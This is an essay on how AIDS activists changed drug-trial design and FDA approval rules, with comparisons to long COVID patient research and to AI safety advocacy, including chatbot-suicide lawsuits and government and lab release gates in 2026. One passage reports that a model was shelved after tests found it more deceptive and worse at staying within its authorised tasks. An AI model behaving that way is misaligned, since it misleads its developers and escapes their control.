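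Feinstein's distinction reached the activists through a book by a Yale ethicist and then through John James's newsletter, *AIDS Treatment News*. They could now criticise the trials in terms that Feinstein, a Yale professor, had already published in a medical journal. They also had allies at NIH, where some statisticians thought researchers' entry rules were needlessly narrow. Susan Ellenberg, the chief statistician for the AIDS trials, picked up a copy of ACT UP's research agenda at the 1989 Montreal conference. She disagreed with much of it but found enough good sense in it to invite activists into her working group.

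Activists and the researchers who agreed with them won broader entry rules for trials and more freedom for participants to take other medicines. Researchers were already divided over these issues, so the activists could support one side instead of having to persuade the whole profession that it was wrong.

### Whether knowledge or pressure mattered more

Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024), in *Virtual diversity*, argue that Epstein gives too much credit to political activism. They accept that protest may have persuaded scientists to look at the activists' claims, but they doubt that the activists would have changed anything without knowing enough to propose workable trials of their own.

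Harry Collins and Robert Evans object to the term "lay expert". In a 2002 passage quoted in *Expertise as perspectives in dialogue*, they say that the people it describes are experts whose expertise nobody has certified.

The two accounts are closer than Collins and colleagues suggest. Epstein calls learning the language of medicine the most crucial way to gain credibility, and says conventional political power was necessary only at certain points. They disagree more about how widely other groups can follow the AIDS activists' example. Epstein saw patients with breast cancer, Lyme disease and chronic fatigue starting to make similar demands, though none had yet challenged research methods as deeply. Collins and colleagues think outsiders will rarely learn a science as thoroughly as the AIDS activists did.

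Collins and colleagues would rather have scientists do more of the learning. After fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear accident landed on the hills of Cumbria in 1986, British government scientists advising on contaminated sheep ignored what the farmers knew about their animals. The scientists could have learned the relevant facts by spending time with the farmers, and no farmer would have needed to become an expert on radiation. Collins and colleagues call this "virtual diversity". They concede that scientists may do it badly, talking briefly to a few people and then claiming to speak for them.

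Their greatest worry is influence without competence. South African President Thabo Mbeki had more political power than ACT UP ever did, but he relied on fringe science when he refused to distribute antiretroviral drugs. Babies whom the drugs might have protected were born with HIV.

The AIDS campaign can't show how much knowledge and pressure each contributed, because the same movement supplied both. The women of ACT UP knew their subject and still had to stage a sit-in and threaten another to get a meeting, so knowledge was not always enough. But protesters without that knowledge could not have rewritten a trial's entry rules. Activists probably got officials to listen mainly through pressure, then shaped what changed mainly through their knowledge.

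### What expertise cost the movement

As the leading activists learned more about trials, many came to think more like the researchers. In the late 1980s they had mocked the worship of "clean data". A few years later, as hopes of a quick cure faded and doubts about existing drugs grew, some of the leaders wanted stricter trials that would give firmer answers. Other activists accused them of conservatism and of being seduced by science.

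Epstein found little or no evidence that researchers had co-opted the activist experts in any fundamental sense. Some of the change in their views may have come from learning, since people who have watched several promising drugs fail have good reason to want better evidence. But they were also more inclined to expect success from drugs than from alternative treatments, and they had gained some power over which subjects their movement discussed. Jason Heyman recalled that when he tried to raise alternative treatments at a national meeting of community representatives, a prominent activist told him to leave the room.

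The sociologist Gilbert Elbaz described a gap in ACT UP New York between the "lay expert" activists and the "lay lay" ones. At treatment committee meetings around 1990, the core members spoke in acronyms and complained of overwork, while twenty or thirty people sat at the back, mostly silent. The experts had tried to share what they knew through newsletters and glossaries, but few newcomers could catch up with people who had been studying for years. The movement had recreated some of the division between experts and everyone else that it was trying to break down.

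### Long COVID patients as researchers

Patients with long COVID, the illness that can persist for months or years after a coronavirus infection, started with research. In early 2020 the public was hearing that most infected people would recover within two weeks. Thousands who had not recovered found each other online, and one of them, the researcher Elisa Perego, coined the name "long COVID". *Co-creating a social science research agenda for Long Covid* describes long COVID as the first condition that patients named and defined.

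Five members of one support group formed the Patient-Led Research Collaborative. McCorkell, Assaf and colleagues (2021) recount in *Patient-Led Research Collaborative* that the founders already had relevant professional skills, so they did not have to learn the terminology first. They opened their first survey on 21 April 2020 and had received 640 responses by 2 May. Nine days later, while all of them were still ill, they published a report.

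Almost half of the respondents (47.8%) had been unable to get a coronavirus test, and another 27.5% had tested negative. A conventional study might have excluded both groups. The patients included them and found that people with positive and negative results had similar symptoms. The main difference was when they were tested, around day 10 of the illness for those who tested positive and day 16 for those who tested negative. This suggested that many of the negative tests came too late to detect the virus, although some people who tested negative could have had a different illness.

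A second survey covered 3,762 people and recorded 205 symptoms in ten organ systems over seven months. Nearly a quarter of respondents were too ill to work. People who had recovered had little reason to spend an hour on a questionnaire about symptoms, and the survey had no comparison group of people who had never been infected. It therefore could not show how common long COVID was or which symptoms the virus had caused. But it documented problems that doctors were overlooking, particularly neurological ones.

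Official bodies responded quickly. The group presented its findings to the World Health Organization (WHO), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and NIH, and contributed to Britain's clinical guideline. *Centering Patients in Long COVID Research* (Vastag, 2025) reports that the WHO created diagnostic codes for the condition in September 2020, after meeting patient groups. The Patient-Led Research Collaborative says that its presentation, made alongside other advocates, led the WHO to recognize long COVID. That is the group's own account, and the growing number of sick people would have been hard to ignore for much longer. McCorkell (2021) told a House committee that by April 2021 the group's work had contributed to more than 70 scientific papers, clinical guides and policy documents.

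Patients won the argument over testing after four years, when the US National Academies published a definition of long COVID in June 2024 that used the patients' name for it and did not require a positive test. More than 1,300 people contributed, according to Science News' *Long COVID finally gets a universal definition*. Harvey Fineberg, who chaired the committee, admitted that doctors might mislabel some people who were ill for other reasons. The committee accepted that risk so that patients who had never been able to get a test would not be denied care. The choice is harder for research, because a treatment that helps one kind of patient may appear useless in a trial that enrols many kinds.

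Patients also gave researchers ideas to test. Survivor Corps, another online group, polled its members about vaccination. Forty per cent of respondents with long COVID said their symptoms had eased or disappeared afterwards, and 14% said they had got worse. The poll could not separate the effect of a vaccine from ordinary changes in symptoms, but it prompted scientists to study the question in the laboratory. *Impact of COVID-19 vaccination on symptoms and immune phenotypes in vaccine-naïve individuals* reports that patient groups then helped to design that study and recruit participants.

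Long COVID patients had much less control over the largest American research programme on the condition. In December 2020 Congress gave NIH $1.15 billion to study it, which NIH used to set up an initiative called RECOVER. Patients on its advisory groups regularly said that the scientists ignored them. When RECOVER announced its first treatment trials in 2023, it planned to test physical and cognitive exercises, although many people with long COVID become sicker after exertion. After patients protested, the organisers excluded anyone diagnosed with that symptom. Vastag, a journalist with a similar illness, reported that no long COVID treatment had FDA approval by early 2025.

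One of the patients' successes came through a scientist with conventional credentials. Billy Hanlon, an activist in Minneapolis, persuaded the head of RECOVER's Illinois centre to bring in Leonard Jason, a psychologist who had spent years studying chronic fatigue syndrome. Many people with long COVID appear to meet the criteria for that illness. In *Methodologic and Policy Efforts to Improve a National Long COVID Study*, Jason (2024) recalls that RECOVER was already collecting data when his subcommittee examined its questionnaire for adults. The questionnaire covered only seven of the fourteen symptoms needed to identify the syndrome.

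After months of meetings, RECOVER added a version of the missing questions, and it later changed its questionnaire for children too. Jason had developed the fourteen-question form, so he was not a neutral judge of it. He also wanted RECOVER to recruit 200 people who had developed chronic fatigue syndrome before the pandemic, for comparison. His group spent a year getting approval from several committees, but nobody funded the study.

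Long COVID patients were competent and had good data, but they do not appear to have had the influence over trial recruitment that AIDS activists had. They changed the illness's name, its definition and some of the research questions, while NIH kept control of the main decisions. The comparison is rough, since long COVID varies between patients and no laboratory test can reliably identify it. Still, it gives some support to Epstein's view that knowledge is more effective when researchers also need something from the people who have it.

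### What AI safety advocates have and what they lack

Many AI safety advocates already know the field's technical language. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected scientists in the field, signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. So did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Few ACT UP members had such credentials, but the signatories' credibility did not give them control over what the labs did next. Technical study may be more useful to the protesters, parents and community groups now joining the debate.

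Advocates could also join disputes among AI researchers, such as whether to favour clean tests or realistic ones, a choice Feinstein would have recognised. A developer can test a chatbot by scoring its replies to a standard set of short prompts. Such tests are cheap to run and easy to repeat, which makes it simple to compare models. But real users may return to the same chatbot every night for months, and in August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones.

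Here too, the moral and methodological arguments both support the same change, which is to test long conversations. This would help protect vulnerable users, and a company would learn more about how its product behaves in ordinary use. An advocate could make that case without settling any argument about superintelligence.

Speaking for people whose cooperation a lab needs is much harder for AI safety advocates. Losing 200 of its 1,000 patients endangers a trial, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can lose 200 without anyone noticing. Users' wishes may also conflict with safety. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many people who had grown attached to it complained, and the company restored it to paying customers within days. Soon afterward, parents blamed the same model for their child's death.

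### Bereaved families

Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of conversations with one of the company's chatbots. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their son Adam, who was 16. In their complaint, they quoted at length from his conversations with ChatGPT and alleged that the company's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but that nobody had stepped in.

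OpenAI denied responsibility and told the court that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. One person's history cannot establish what caused a suicide, or how often chatbots make people in crisis better or worse. But the Raines had a record of one vulnerable teenager's use over months, which outside researchers seldom see. Like the first long COVID survey, it drew attention to a problem that the experts' usual methods could miss.

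Matthew Raine and Garcia testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025. Raine quoted Sam Altman's argument that AI companies should release their systems and learn from feedback while the stakes are relatively low, and asked, "Low stakes for who?" His question was moral, but it also challenged a method of research in which the public finds the faults after release.

Several changes followed over the next four months:

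| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT. |
| October 2025 | California passed a law requiring companies that run companion chatbots to have procedures for suicidal users. Garcia had campaigned for it. |
| October 2025 | OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. |
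| October 2025 | Character.AI said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and other families. |

The families were not the only cause. Federal regulators opened an inquiry into companion chatbots five days before the hearing, and state attorneys general had warned AI companies about children's safety in August. But the lawsuits gave officials and reporters specific cases to ask about and put the companies at risk of paying damages.

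Most of these changes restricted products or children's access to them, and did not alter what the labs studied. OpenAI's estimate was an exception, because it measured a harm that outsiders could not count. OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was more than a million people. The company also said it had consulted more than 170 clinicians about how its models should respond, which is close to what Collins and colleagues want scientists to do.

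The families' power comes from courts, legislators and public sympathy, so they resemble ACT UP's demonstrators more than its clinical trial participants. A lawsuit can also settle before reaching a court trial that might have made internal documents public. Parents who want chatbots to be safe for teenagers have not necessarily agreed to support research on whether advanced models deceive their developers. Safety groups that claim to speak for these parents would face the objection that Abrams made to the AIDS activists.

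### Lab employees

Employees come closer to the power that trial participants had, because a lab cannot build its next model if enough of them refuse to work on it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The employees had prevailed over a board with legal control of the company, but their aim was to reinstate Altman, and many of them stood to gain from a planned sale of staff shares.

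Safety researchers have less power when they act alone. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI smarter than humans. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, resigned the following May. He said the team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor. His departure did not oblige OpenAI to change its priorities.

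Staff at AI labs have won somewhat more freedom to speak. In May 2024, reporters revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and the company then said it would not enforce them. The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a right to warn the public about risks. A California law passed in 2025 protects some lab employees who report catastrophic dangers. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, the Associated Press reported, and people still disagree about how safe it is to speak up.

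A closer counterpart to the AIDS activists' influence over trial enrolment would be an agreement among engineers not to work on a model's release until the company had completed a particular safety test. Management could meet that demand without halting AI development. The agreement would need support well beyond the safety teams, from people whose pay and shares depend on releasing models quickly. It might also have to come soon, before automation weakens the staff's bargaining power.

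## How AIDS activists changed drug trials and approval rules

In March 1987, just as ACT UP was forming, the FDA approved AZT without waiting for a phase 3 trial. Scientists had begun testing the drug against HIV in the laboratory only about two years earlier. The main evidence was a trial in which 145 patients took AZT and 137 took a placebo. Epstein recounts that the board monitoring the trial stopped it early, when 19 people in the placebo group and one in the AZT group had died.

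The agency was therefore able to move fast before ACT UP put any pressure on it. Activists objected to the trial's design, because it could succeed only if enough people on the placebo died and it barred participants from taking other medicines. Over the next few years activists helped change who could join a trial, who ran it, who could get a drug before approval, and what evidence the FDA accepted. Some of them later decided that the FDA was accepting too little evidence.

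### Entry rules and other medicines

In the late 1980s, AIDS trials commonly excluded people who took certain other medicines or whose blood tests fell outside a set range. Jim Eigo told a meeting of trial specialists in 1990 that researchers at one New York site had screened 150 people with AIDS for trials of ddI, a drug related to AZT, and found three who qualified. Jonathan Wadleigh, a Boston activist with haemophilia, noticed that the standard protocol wording excluded anyone with raised liver enzymes, which are common in people with haemophilia.

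Researchers wanted these limits so that they could make clean comparisons. David Byar, a statistician at the National Cancer Institute, thought many of the limits were unnecessary. Random assignment should spread people who take other medicines evenly across both groups, so those medicines will not favour either group. Byar also wanted to include patients with abnormal blood tests, because doctors would give them the drug once it was on sale, and somebody needed to find out first whether they could tolerate it. Paul Volberding, the AIDS researcher, pointed out that results from a varied group apply to more patients, but the trial becomes less efficient.

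In October 1990 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two articles that supported the activists on most of these points. Byar and other statisticians called for flexible entry rules and asked patients' organisations to help plan trials. Thomas Merigan, an AIDS researcher at Stanford, wrote that no participant should have to go without treatment for opportunistic infections.

Few of these ideas were new. Cancer researchers already used many of them, and the statistician Susan Ellenberg said the activists wanted "pretty much" what the statisticians wanted. The statisticians had argued for the changes for years, but AIDS researchers adopted them only after activists argued for them too. The activists also compromised. Eigo had once seen no need for placebos, but by 1991 he accepted them in short trials that could settle an important question.

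### Trials in doctors' offices

The deadliest opportunistic infection was a form of pneumonia, which doctors hoped to prevent by having patients inhale a drug called pentamidine. In February 1987 researchers in the government's network rated a trial of the drug as a high priority, but they did not start recruiting patients until June 1988. Meanwhile, a group of activists, including Michael Callen, asked Anthony Fauci to recommend the drug. Fauci refused because there was no data showing that it worked. Callen went back to New York and told his colleagues, "We're going to have to test it ourselves."

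That same month, people with AIDS and sympathetic doctors had opened an organisation in New York that could do this, the Community Research Initiative. In San Francisco, doctors with many AIDS patients had formed a similar network in 1985. In this kind of research, patients' own doctors could hand out the drug and record the results during ordinary appointments. The San Francisco doctors compared several doses and gave nobody a placebo. When Fauci's institute declined to pay for their trial, the drug's manufacturer and the University of California funded it.

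FDA staff visited the New York group, reviewed its methods and paperwork, and were satisfied. In 1989 the agency approved inhaled pentamidine using data from the two groups, the first time it had approved a drug based solely on community research. This is the change from the period that activists and their doctors can most clearly claim, because they did the research themselves while the government's trial was still starting. The method suited simple questions, such as whether a patient gets pneumonia, but most family doctors could not run the elaborate laboratory tests that antiviral trials required.

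### Parallel track

Before 1989, patients who couldn't join a trial had to request unapproved drugs case by case or use a 1987 scheme that generally applied only when trials were finished or nearly so. Parallel track, the activists' scheme that Fauci had endorsed in Montreal, could make a drug available as soon as it had passed phase 1 testing. In September 1989 Bristol-Myers began supplying its drug ddI free to people outside the trials.

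Ellen Cooper, who headed the FDA's antiviral drug division, had warned that early access on this scale could slow or even halt trials. Early access to ddI did neither, and researchers had a clear result from the main trial by 1992. David Kessler, then the FDA commissioner, said in his *IOM 25th Anniversary Lecture* (1994) that 26,000 people had received ddI through parallel track and that the company had collected safety information on nearly 8,000 people outside formal trials. He said this information was part of the reason the agency approved the drug.

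Mark Harrington came to think that the scheme had wasted an opportunity. In *Access versus Answers* (1996), he puts the number of people on ddI at 16,000 and calls the scheme a "giant experiment" that took three years to give an answer. He argues that a much larger trial could have given the same answer in six months and made parallel track unnecessary. But a trial would have randomly assigned many of those people to stay on AZT, the drug they were trying to get away from.

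Parallel track also depended on companies' willingness to give their drugs away. Hoffmann-La Roche restricted free access to ddC, another relative of AZT, so amateur chemists made it and buyers' clubs sold it. Derek Hodel, who ran one of the clubs, estimated that as many as 10,000 people were taking the bootleg version by late 1991. According to Harrington, the FDA tested samples and found that some pills contained no ddC and others had ten times the recommended dose.

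### The bargain behind accelerated approval

Free drugs for people outside trials could not replace approval, because companies had little reason to keep giving drugs away and insurers rarely paid for experimental treatment. Before approving an AIDS antiviral, the FDA wanted trials showing that the drug reduced deaths or opportunistic infections. John James, the newsletter editor, called these "dinosaur trials" because they were huge and took years. He and Martin Delaney campaigned for the FDA to approve drugs sooner if they raised patients' CD4 counts, on condition that companies later proved a real benefit.

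Vice President Dan Quayle's Council on Competitiveness, which existed to remove regulations on business, quickly endorsed the idea. Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman who usually supported AIDS activists, feared that companies would sell drugs that failed to meet existing standards for safety and effectiveness. David Barr of ACT UP New York also worried that a badly designed policy would make it impossible to collect good data.

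Everyone agreed that a low CD4 count was a bad sign for a patient. Fauci thought a drug that kept the count up must therefore have some value. Ellenberg was not so sure, because a measurement can predict well who will become ill and still be a poor guide to whether a drug is helping.

Heart specialists had recently learned this from a trial of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. People with certain irregular heartbeats are more likely to die after a heart attack, so specialists had assumed that suppressing those beats would save lives. The drugs did suppress them, but Kessler said that they were associated with a 250% increase in mortality.

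In February 1991 the FDA's outside advisers met to consider CD4 counts. Anastasios Tsiatis, a Harvard statistician, had reanalyzed the data from the first AZT trial. Patients whose counts rose on the drug did better than those whose counts did not, which supported Delaney. But the rise in counts explained only part of AZT's benefit. The advisers still voted unanimously to accept CD4 counts as evidence for drugs of AZT's type.

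Bristol-Myers applied for approval of ddI that April, with phase 1 results from 170 adults and 98 children. Officials then took what Kessler called a "highly unorthodox peek" at a larger trial still running. Among patients who had long taken AZT, CD4 counts kept falling in those who stayed on it, but after eight weeks they had risen in those who switched to ddI. The rise was about 15 cells per cubic millimetre of blood; healthy adults usually have more than 500. The advisers voted five to two in favour of ddI, and the FDA approved it in October 1991. In April 1992 the company presented the trial's clinical results, which showed that patients who switched had done better.

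The evidence for ddC was weaker. In the study that had caused the most excitement, 56 patients took ddC with AZT on six dosing schedules, with no comparison group. CD4 counts rose by an average of about 120 at the higher doses. The advisers voted eight to three to recommend the combination, and the FDA approved it in June 1992. Deborah Cotton, a Harvard physician who voted against both drugs, feared that doctors would end up with many medicines and no way to tell which ones worked.

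The FDA issued its formal accelerated approval regulations that December. It now had several levels of evidence, which Kessler set out in his lecture:

| Route | What the evidence had to show | Could the company charge? |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel track | The drug was "promising" | No |
| Treatment access scheme of 1987 | It "may be effective" | Yes, but most insurers would not pay |
| Accelerated approval | An effect on a surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients | Yes, but the company still had to prove the benefit |
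| Traditional approval | "Substantial evidence" of a benefit to patients | Yes |

Activists weren't solely responsible for accelerated approval. President Bush's administration wanted less regulation, which Harrington suspects is partly why Kessler issued the rules. Drug companies also stood to gain from selling their products sooner. But while some conservatives had wanted to abolish the requirement for proof of effectiveness, James and Delaney wanted to postpone part of it. They were largely the source of the idea that a company could sell a drug early if the FDA required it to run a proper trial afterwards.

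Matthews and Iltis (2015), in *Unproven stem cell–based interventions and achieving a compromise policy*, consider the overall compromise an improvement on what came before, when patients were taking untested drugs and sharing trial pills. But they think that once patients could get experimental drugs elsewhere, fewer joined trials, and many studies became slower and less rigorous.

### Concorde

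In August 1989 American researchers stopped a large trial of AZT in people who had HIV but no symptoms. About 1,500 people with CD4 counts below 500 had taken part for an average of 55 weeks. In that time 33 people in the placebo group developed AIDS, compared with 11 on the lower dose of AZT and 14 on the higher one, in groups of about equal size. AZT also raised CD4 counts. In March 1990 the FDA extended its approval of AZT to people like those in the trial. An estimated 600,000 people in the United States fit that description, compared with about 50,000 living with AIDS.

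British, Irish and French researchers were already running a similar trial, called Concorde, and decided to continue. They thought the Americans had shown that AZT delayed illness for about a year, but not that people who started early would be better off in the long run. They randomly assigned 877 people without symptoms to start AZT at once and 872 to take a placebo, then switch to AZT if they developed symptoms. The trial therefore compared early treatment with later treatment, rather than AZT with no treatment.

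The researchers published their first results in April 1993, after following participants for a combined 5,328 years. CD4 counts had risen more in the group that started early. Yet after three years 92% of that group were alive, compared with 93% of the group that waited, and the two groups had developed AIDS-related illness at similar rates. Early in the trial the researchers had seen a hint of benefit like the one in the American study, but it disappeared over time.

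A likely explanation is that HIV mutates. AZT suppressed the virus for a while and raised the CD4 count, but resistant strains then took over. People who started early might also have used up the drug's benefit before they most needed it. The American researchers had warned in their paper that AZT might delay AIDS without lengthening anyone's life.

Defenders of early treatment found weaknesses in the Concorde trial. Its dose of 1,000 milligrams a day was about twice what doctors were prescribing by 1993. After the American result came out, the researchers had also let participants choose to take AZT openly, and 282 of the 872 people in the deferred group did so before they had symptoms. The statisticians still counted these people in the deferred group, as is standard, because people who switch may differ from those who don't. With about a third of the group switching, the trial could have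 missed a modest benefit, though probably not a large one. Volberding's longer follow-up of the American participants, published in 1994, also found that the benefit of early AZT was temporary and that those who took it early did not live longer.

In June 1993, Margaret Fischl presented a large trial of AZT combined with ddC, which the FDA had approved based on CD4 counts. In the trial, 42% of patients on AZT, 43% on ddC and 39% on both became seriously ill or died, a difference that could have been due to chance. The combination had again raised CD4 counts the most. When Fischl emphasised a subgroup that seemed to have benefited, activists from TAG accused her of searching the data for good news. Barr shouted, "You have staked your career on these drugs. I have staked my life."

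### Why TAG asked the FDA to wait

In the summer of 1994, AIDS activists met Kessler at the FDA's offices in Rockville and asked him not to approve HIV drugs too quickly. He remembered other activists climbing the walls of the same building a few years earlier to demand access to drugs.

The drug at issue was Hoffmann-La Roche's saquinavir, one of the first protease inhibitors, which block a different viral enzyme than AZT does. The company was preparing to seek accelerated approval after a 24-week trial of 302 patients, of whom 99 took saquinavir with both AZT and ddC, according to POZ, a magazine for people with HIV. CD4 counts rose most in that group, but the trial was too small and short to show whether anyone lived longer.

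On 16 June TAG and three other organisations wrote to Kessler asking him not to invite an application yet. In *Letter to David Kessler*, Barr, Cox and colleagues (1994) saw a chance to plan research on protease inhibitors properly after "five years of disappointing and contradictory research" on AZT and related drugs. They also worried that if the FDA accepted so little evidence for the first protease inhibitor, the makers of the next ones would have no reason to offer more. Roche had promised further studies of ddC when that drug was approved, and Harrington says it never carried them out.

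At the Rockville meeting, Gregg Gonsalves of the Treatment Action Group (TAG) showed officials an analysis of 16 randomised trials of AZT and similar drugs. According to TAG, a rise in CD4 counts accompanied longer survival in only two of the trials, and overall the counts predicted the outcome about as well as chance.

TAG wanted what statisticians call a large simple trial. According to POZ, doctors would enrol almost anyone with HIV and a CD4 count below 500, and participants would be randomly assigned to one of two doses of saquinavir or a placebo. They would keep taking their usual treatment, and researchers would count how many developed AIDS or died. The trial would enrol up to 18,000 people and last two to five years. BioWorld, a trade publication, called it the largest AIDS trial ever proposed.

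Other activists were furious. POZ's *Protease Inhibited* reports that more than 50 organisations united to defend accelerated approval. People who had run out of treatments could not wait two years for an answer, let alone five. Brenda Lein, who by then worked with Delaney in San Francisco, answered hotline calls from such people and thought the New Yorkers had lost touch with them. TAG replied that many of its own members had HIV. Critics also argued that small companies could not afford giant trials, and some said the benefit of a truly effective drug would be obvious in a small one.

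TAG supported early access to drugs, with conditions. Cox, Davidson and colleagues (1994) firmly backed it, including parallel track, in *A Report to the FDA Antiviral Drugs Advisory Committee*. Harrington (1995), in *Position Paper on Accelerated Approval for INVIRASE Brand Saquinavir*, lists what the group wanted in return. A company should have trials well under way that could show whether its drug prolonged life or delayed illness, good results on both CD4 counts and the amount of virus in the blood, adequate safety data, and a programme for people outside the trials. Spencer Cox, a TAG member, said in Time's *Let's Not Be Too Hasty* that "we were naive" and that "there are standards for a reason", conceding that activists had misjudged the old rules.

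Roche refused to run the 18,000-person trial, and Kessler kept accelerated approval. But Roche expanded one of its main saquinavir trials from 1,500 to 3,000 people, which Harrington credits to TAG's pressure. The FDA granted saquinavir accelerated approval in late 1995. In May 1996, Roche released trial results showing that the drug prolonged survival in people with advanced disease when they took it with one of the older drugs. This supports TAG's critics, since some patients might have gained from having it sooner, although nobody could have known that in 1994 from a 24-week trial.

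### The ritonavir trial

Cox had studied theatre and literature and moved to New York to become an actor. He helped shape a trial of another protease inhibitor, ritonavir. Its maker, Abbott, was more receptive to TAG's ideas than Roche was.

In its trial, Abbott randomly assigned people with advanced AIDS to ritonavir or a placebo, but everyone could also take whichever of the older antivirals they and their doctors preferred. The placebo group therefore received ordinary care, whereas in a conventional placebo trial half the participants might have had to give up treatment. The participants' other treatments varied, but random assignment spread that variation across both groups, as Byar had argued it would. The researchers counted illnesses and deaths instead of relying on CD4 counts.

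The trial enrolled 1,090 people. Epstein reports that 4.8% of the ritonavir group died, compared with 8.4% of the placebo group. If the groups were the same size, that would be about 26 deaths on ritonavir and 46 on placebo, or about 43% fewer. Harrington rounds this up to 50%. Chance alone would produce a difference in deaths this large in fewer than one in fifty trials.

Abbott had this answer after about six months because the participants were so ill. In Concorde, 7% to 8% of participants died over three years, while a slightly larger share of the ritonavir trial's placebo group died in about six months. If ritonavir had cut deaths by the same proportion in people as healthy as Concorde's participants, researchers would have needed roughly seven times as many people to get an equally clear result in the same time. Abbott's answer therefore applied to people with advanced AIDS and didn't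 settle when healthier people should start treatment, which was part of what TAG had wanted to learn from 18,000 participants.

In early 1996 the FDA gave Abbott's drug ritonavir full approval within days of its advisers' recommendation. Merck's rival drug, indinavir, received accelerated approval 42 days after Merck applied. Abbott had shown that a company could produce evidence about survival without falling behind its competitors.

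As TAG had argued, a survival trial was possible, though the group's critics were right that it did not need 18,000 people. Harrington gives his own group much of the credit for the result, but he is not a neutral source. Ritonavir was also a much better drug than ddC, and no trial design could have produced the same result with ddC. But without TAG's campaign, Abbott might well have settled for CD4 counts, since the FDA had accepted them from other companies.

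### What made these changes possible

Activists could change the standard of evidence because one agency, the FDA, controlled it. When FDA officials changed what they would accept, every drug company had to pay attention. Officials also had a lot of discretion in applying the law. Kessler changed how the agency applied the 1962 law by issuing regulations, while Congress left the law itself in place. The activists had to persuade a few officials and advisers, whose names they knew and whose meetings they could attend.

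Everybody also agreed that an AIDS drug should keep people alive, even the activists in New York and San Francisco, who disagreed bitterly with each other about CD4 counts. Deaths were easy to count and, among the sickest patients, common enough for a trial to show a difference within months. Researchers could therefore check a surrogate such as CD4 counts against deaths and find out when it was misleading, as they did in the Concorde trial. Even so, the FDA has had trouble getting companies to finish the trials it requires after accelerated approval.

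### Gates on AI releases in late 2026

The United States has no equivalent of the FDA for AI, but the federal government has begun to intervene before and after releases. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that companies now face licensing in practice.

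This gives officials some of the FDA's power to stop a product, but without a published standard of proof. Bristol-Myers knew what it had to show to keep ddI on the market, and activists could read the rules and propose better ones. The administration would not disclose how the framework operates, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Advocates who want stricter tests don't know which tests the government uses or what result would lead it to block a model.

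The European Union has public rules, but it does not approve models before release either. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies with the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules since August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The companies do most of the testing themselves, though the Commission can demand information, run its own evaluations and order a company to withdraw a model. The Act's separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products it already regulates.

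The labs also set their own release standards, which can stop a release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, after it fell short in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and said that month in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

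Shelving a finished model is expensive, so the decision is good evidence that OpenAI takes its standard seriously. But the company wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, and it can change the standard. In April 2025 it said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Its alignment tests are also surrogates, because they measure how a model behaves before release rather than the harm it might do afterwards. AIDS researchers learned how far they could trust CD4 counts by following thousands of patients until some of them died. AI developers have much less evidence about how well a good test result predicts what a model will do once millions of people use it.

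## When advocacy ran ahead of the evidence

AIDS activists who wanted a drug had to deal with the FDA, which could ask for a trial in return. Breast cancer patients who wanted a bone marrow transplant in the 1990s did not need the agency's permission, because it approves drugs and a transplant is a procedure. They only needed somebody to pay for it, and with help from sympathetic juries and legislators, they usually got the money. Tens of thousands of women went through a brutal treatment that nobody had shown to work.

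### Bone marrow transplants for breast cancer

Chemotherapy damages the bone marrow, which makes blood cells, so doctors can safely give only so much of it. A transplant let doctors give more. They removed stem cells from the patient's own marrow or blood, froze them, gave her two to ten times the normal dose, and then put the cells back. In early studies without proper comparison groups, women who had transplants seemed to do better than other patients. But doctors tended to choose women healthy enough to get through the treatment, who might have lived longer anyway.

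A transplant cost from $80,000 to more than $150,000, compared with $15,000 to $40,000 for ordinary chemotherapy, according to *Health Insurance* (1996), a report by the GAO, the congressional auditor. Many insurers refused to pay, saying the treatment was experimental, and patients sued them. In December 1993 a California jury awarded $89 million to a man whose wife had died after their insurer refused to cover the treatment.

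GAO interviewed officials at 12 insurers. Seven called the treatment experimental, yet all 12 paid for it, and only one required patients to join a trial. Nine mentioned lawsuits or the threat of them as a reason for paying. By June 1995 at least seven states had passed laws on coverage, and the number eventually reached 11. The federal personnel office admitted to GAO that the evidence was mixed, but it still ordered the health plans that served 9 million government employees, retirees and relatives to pay, whether or not the patient was in a trial.

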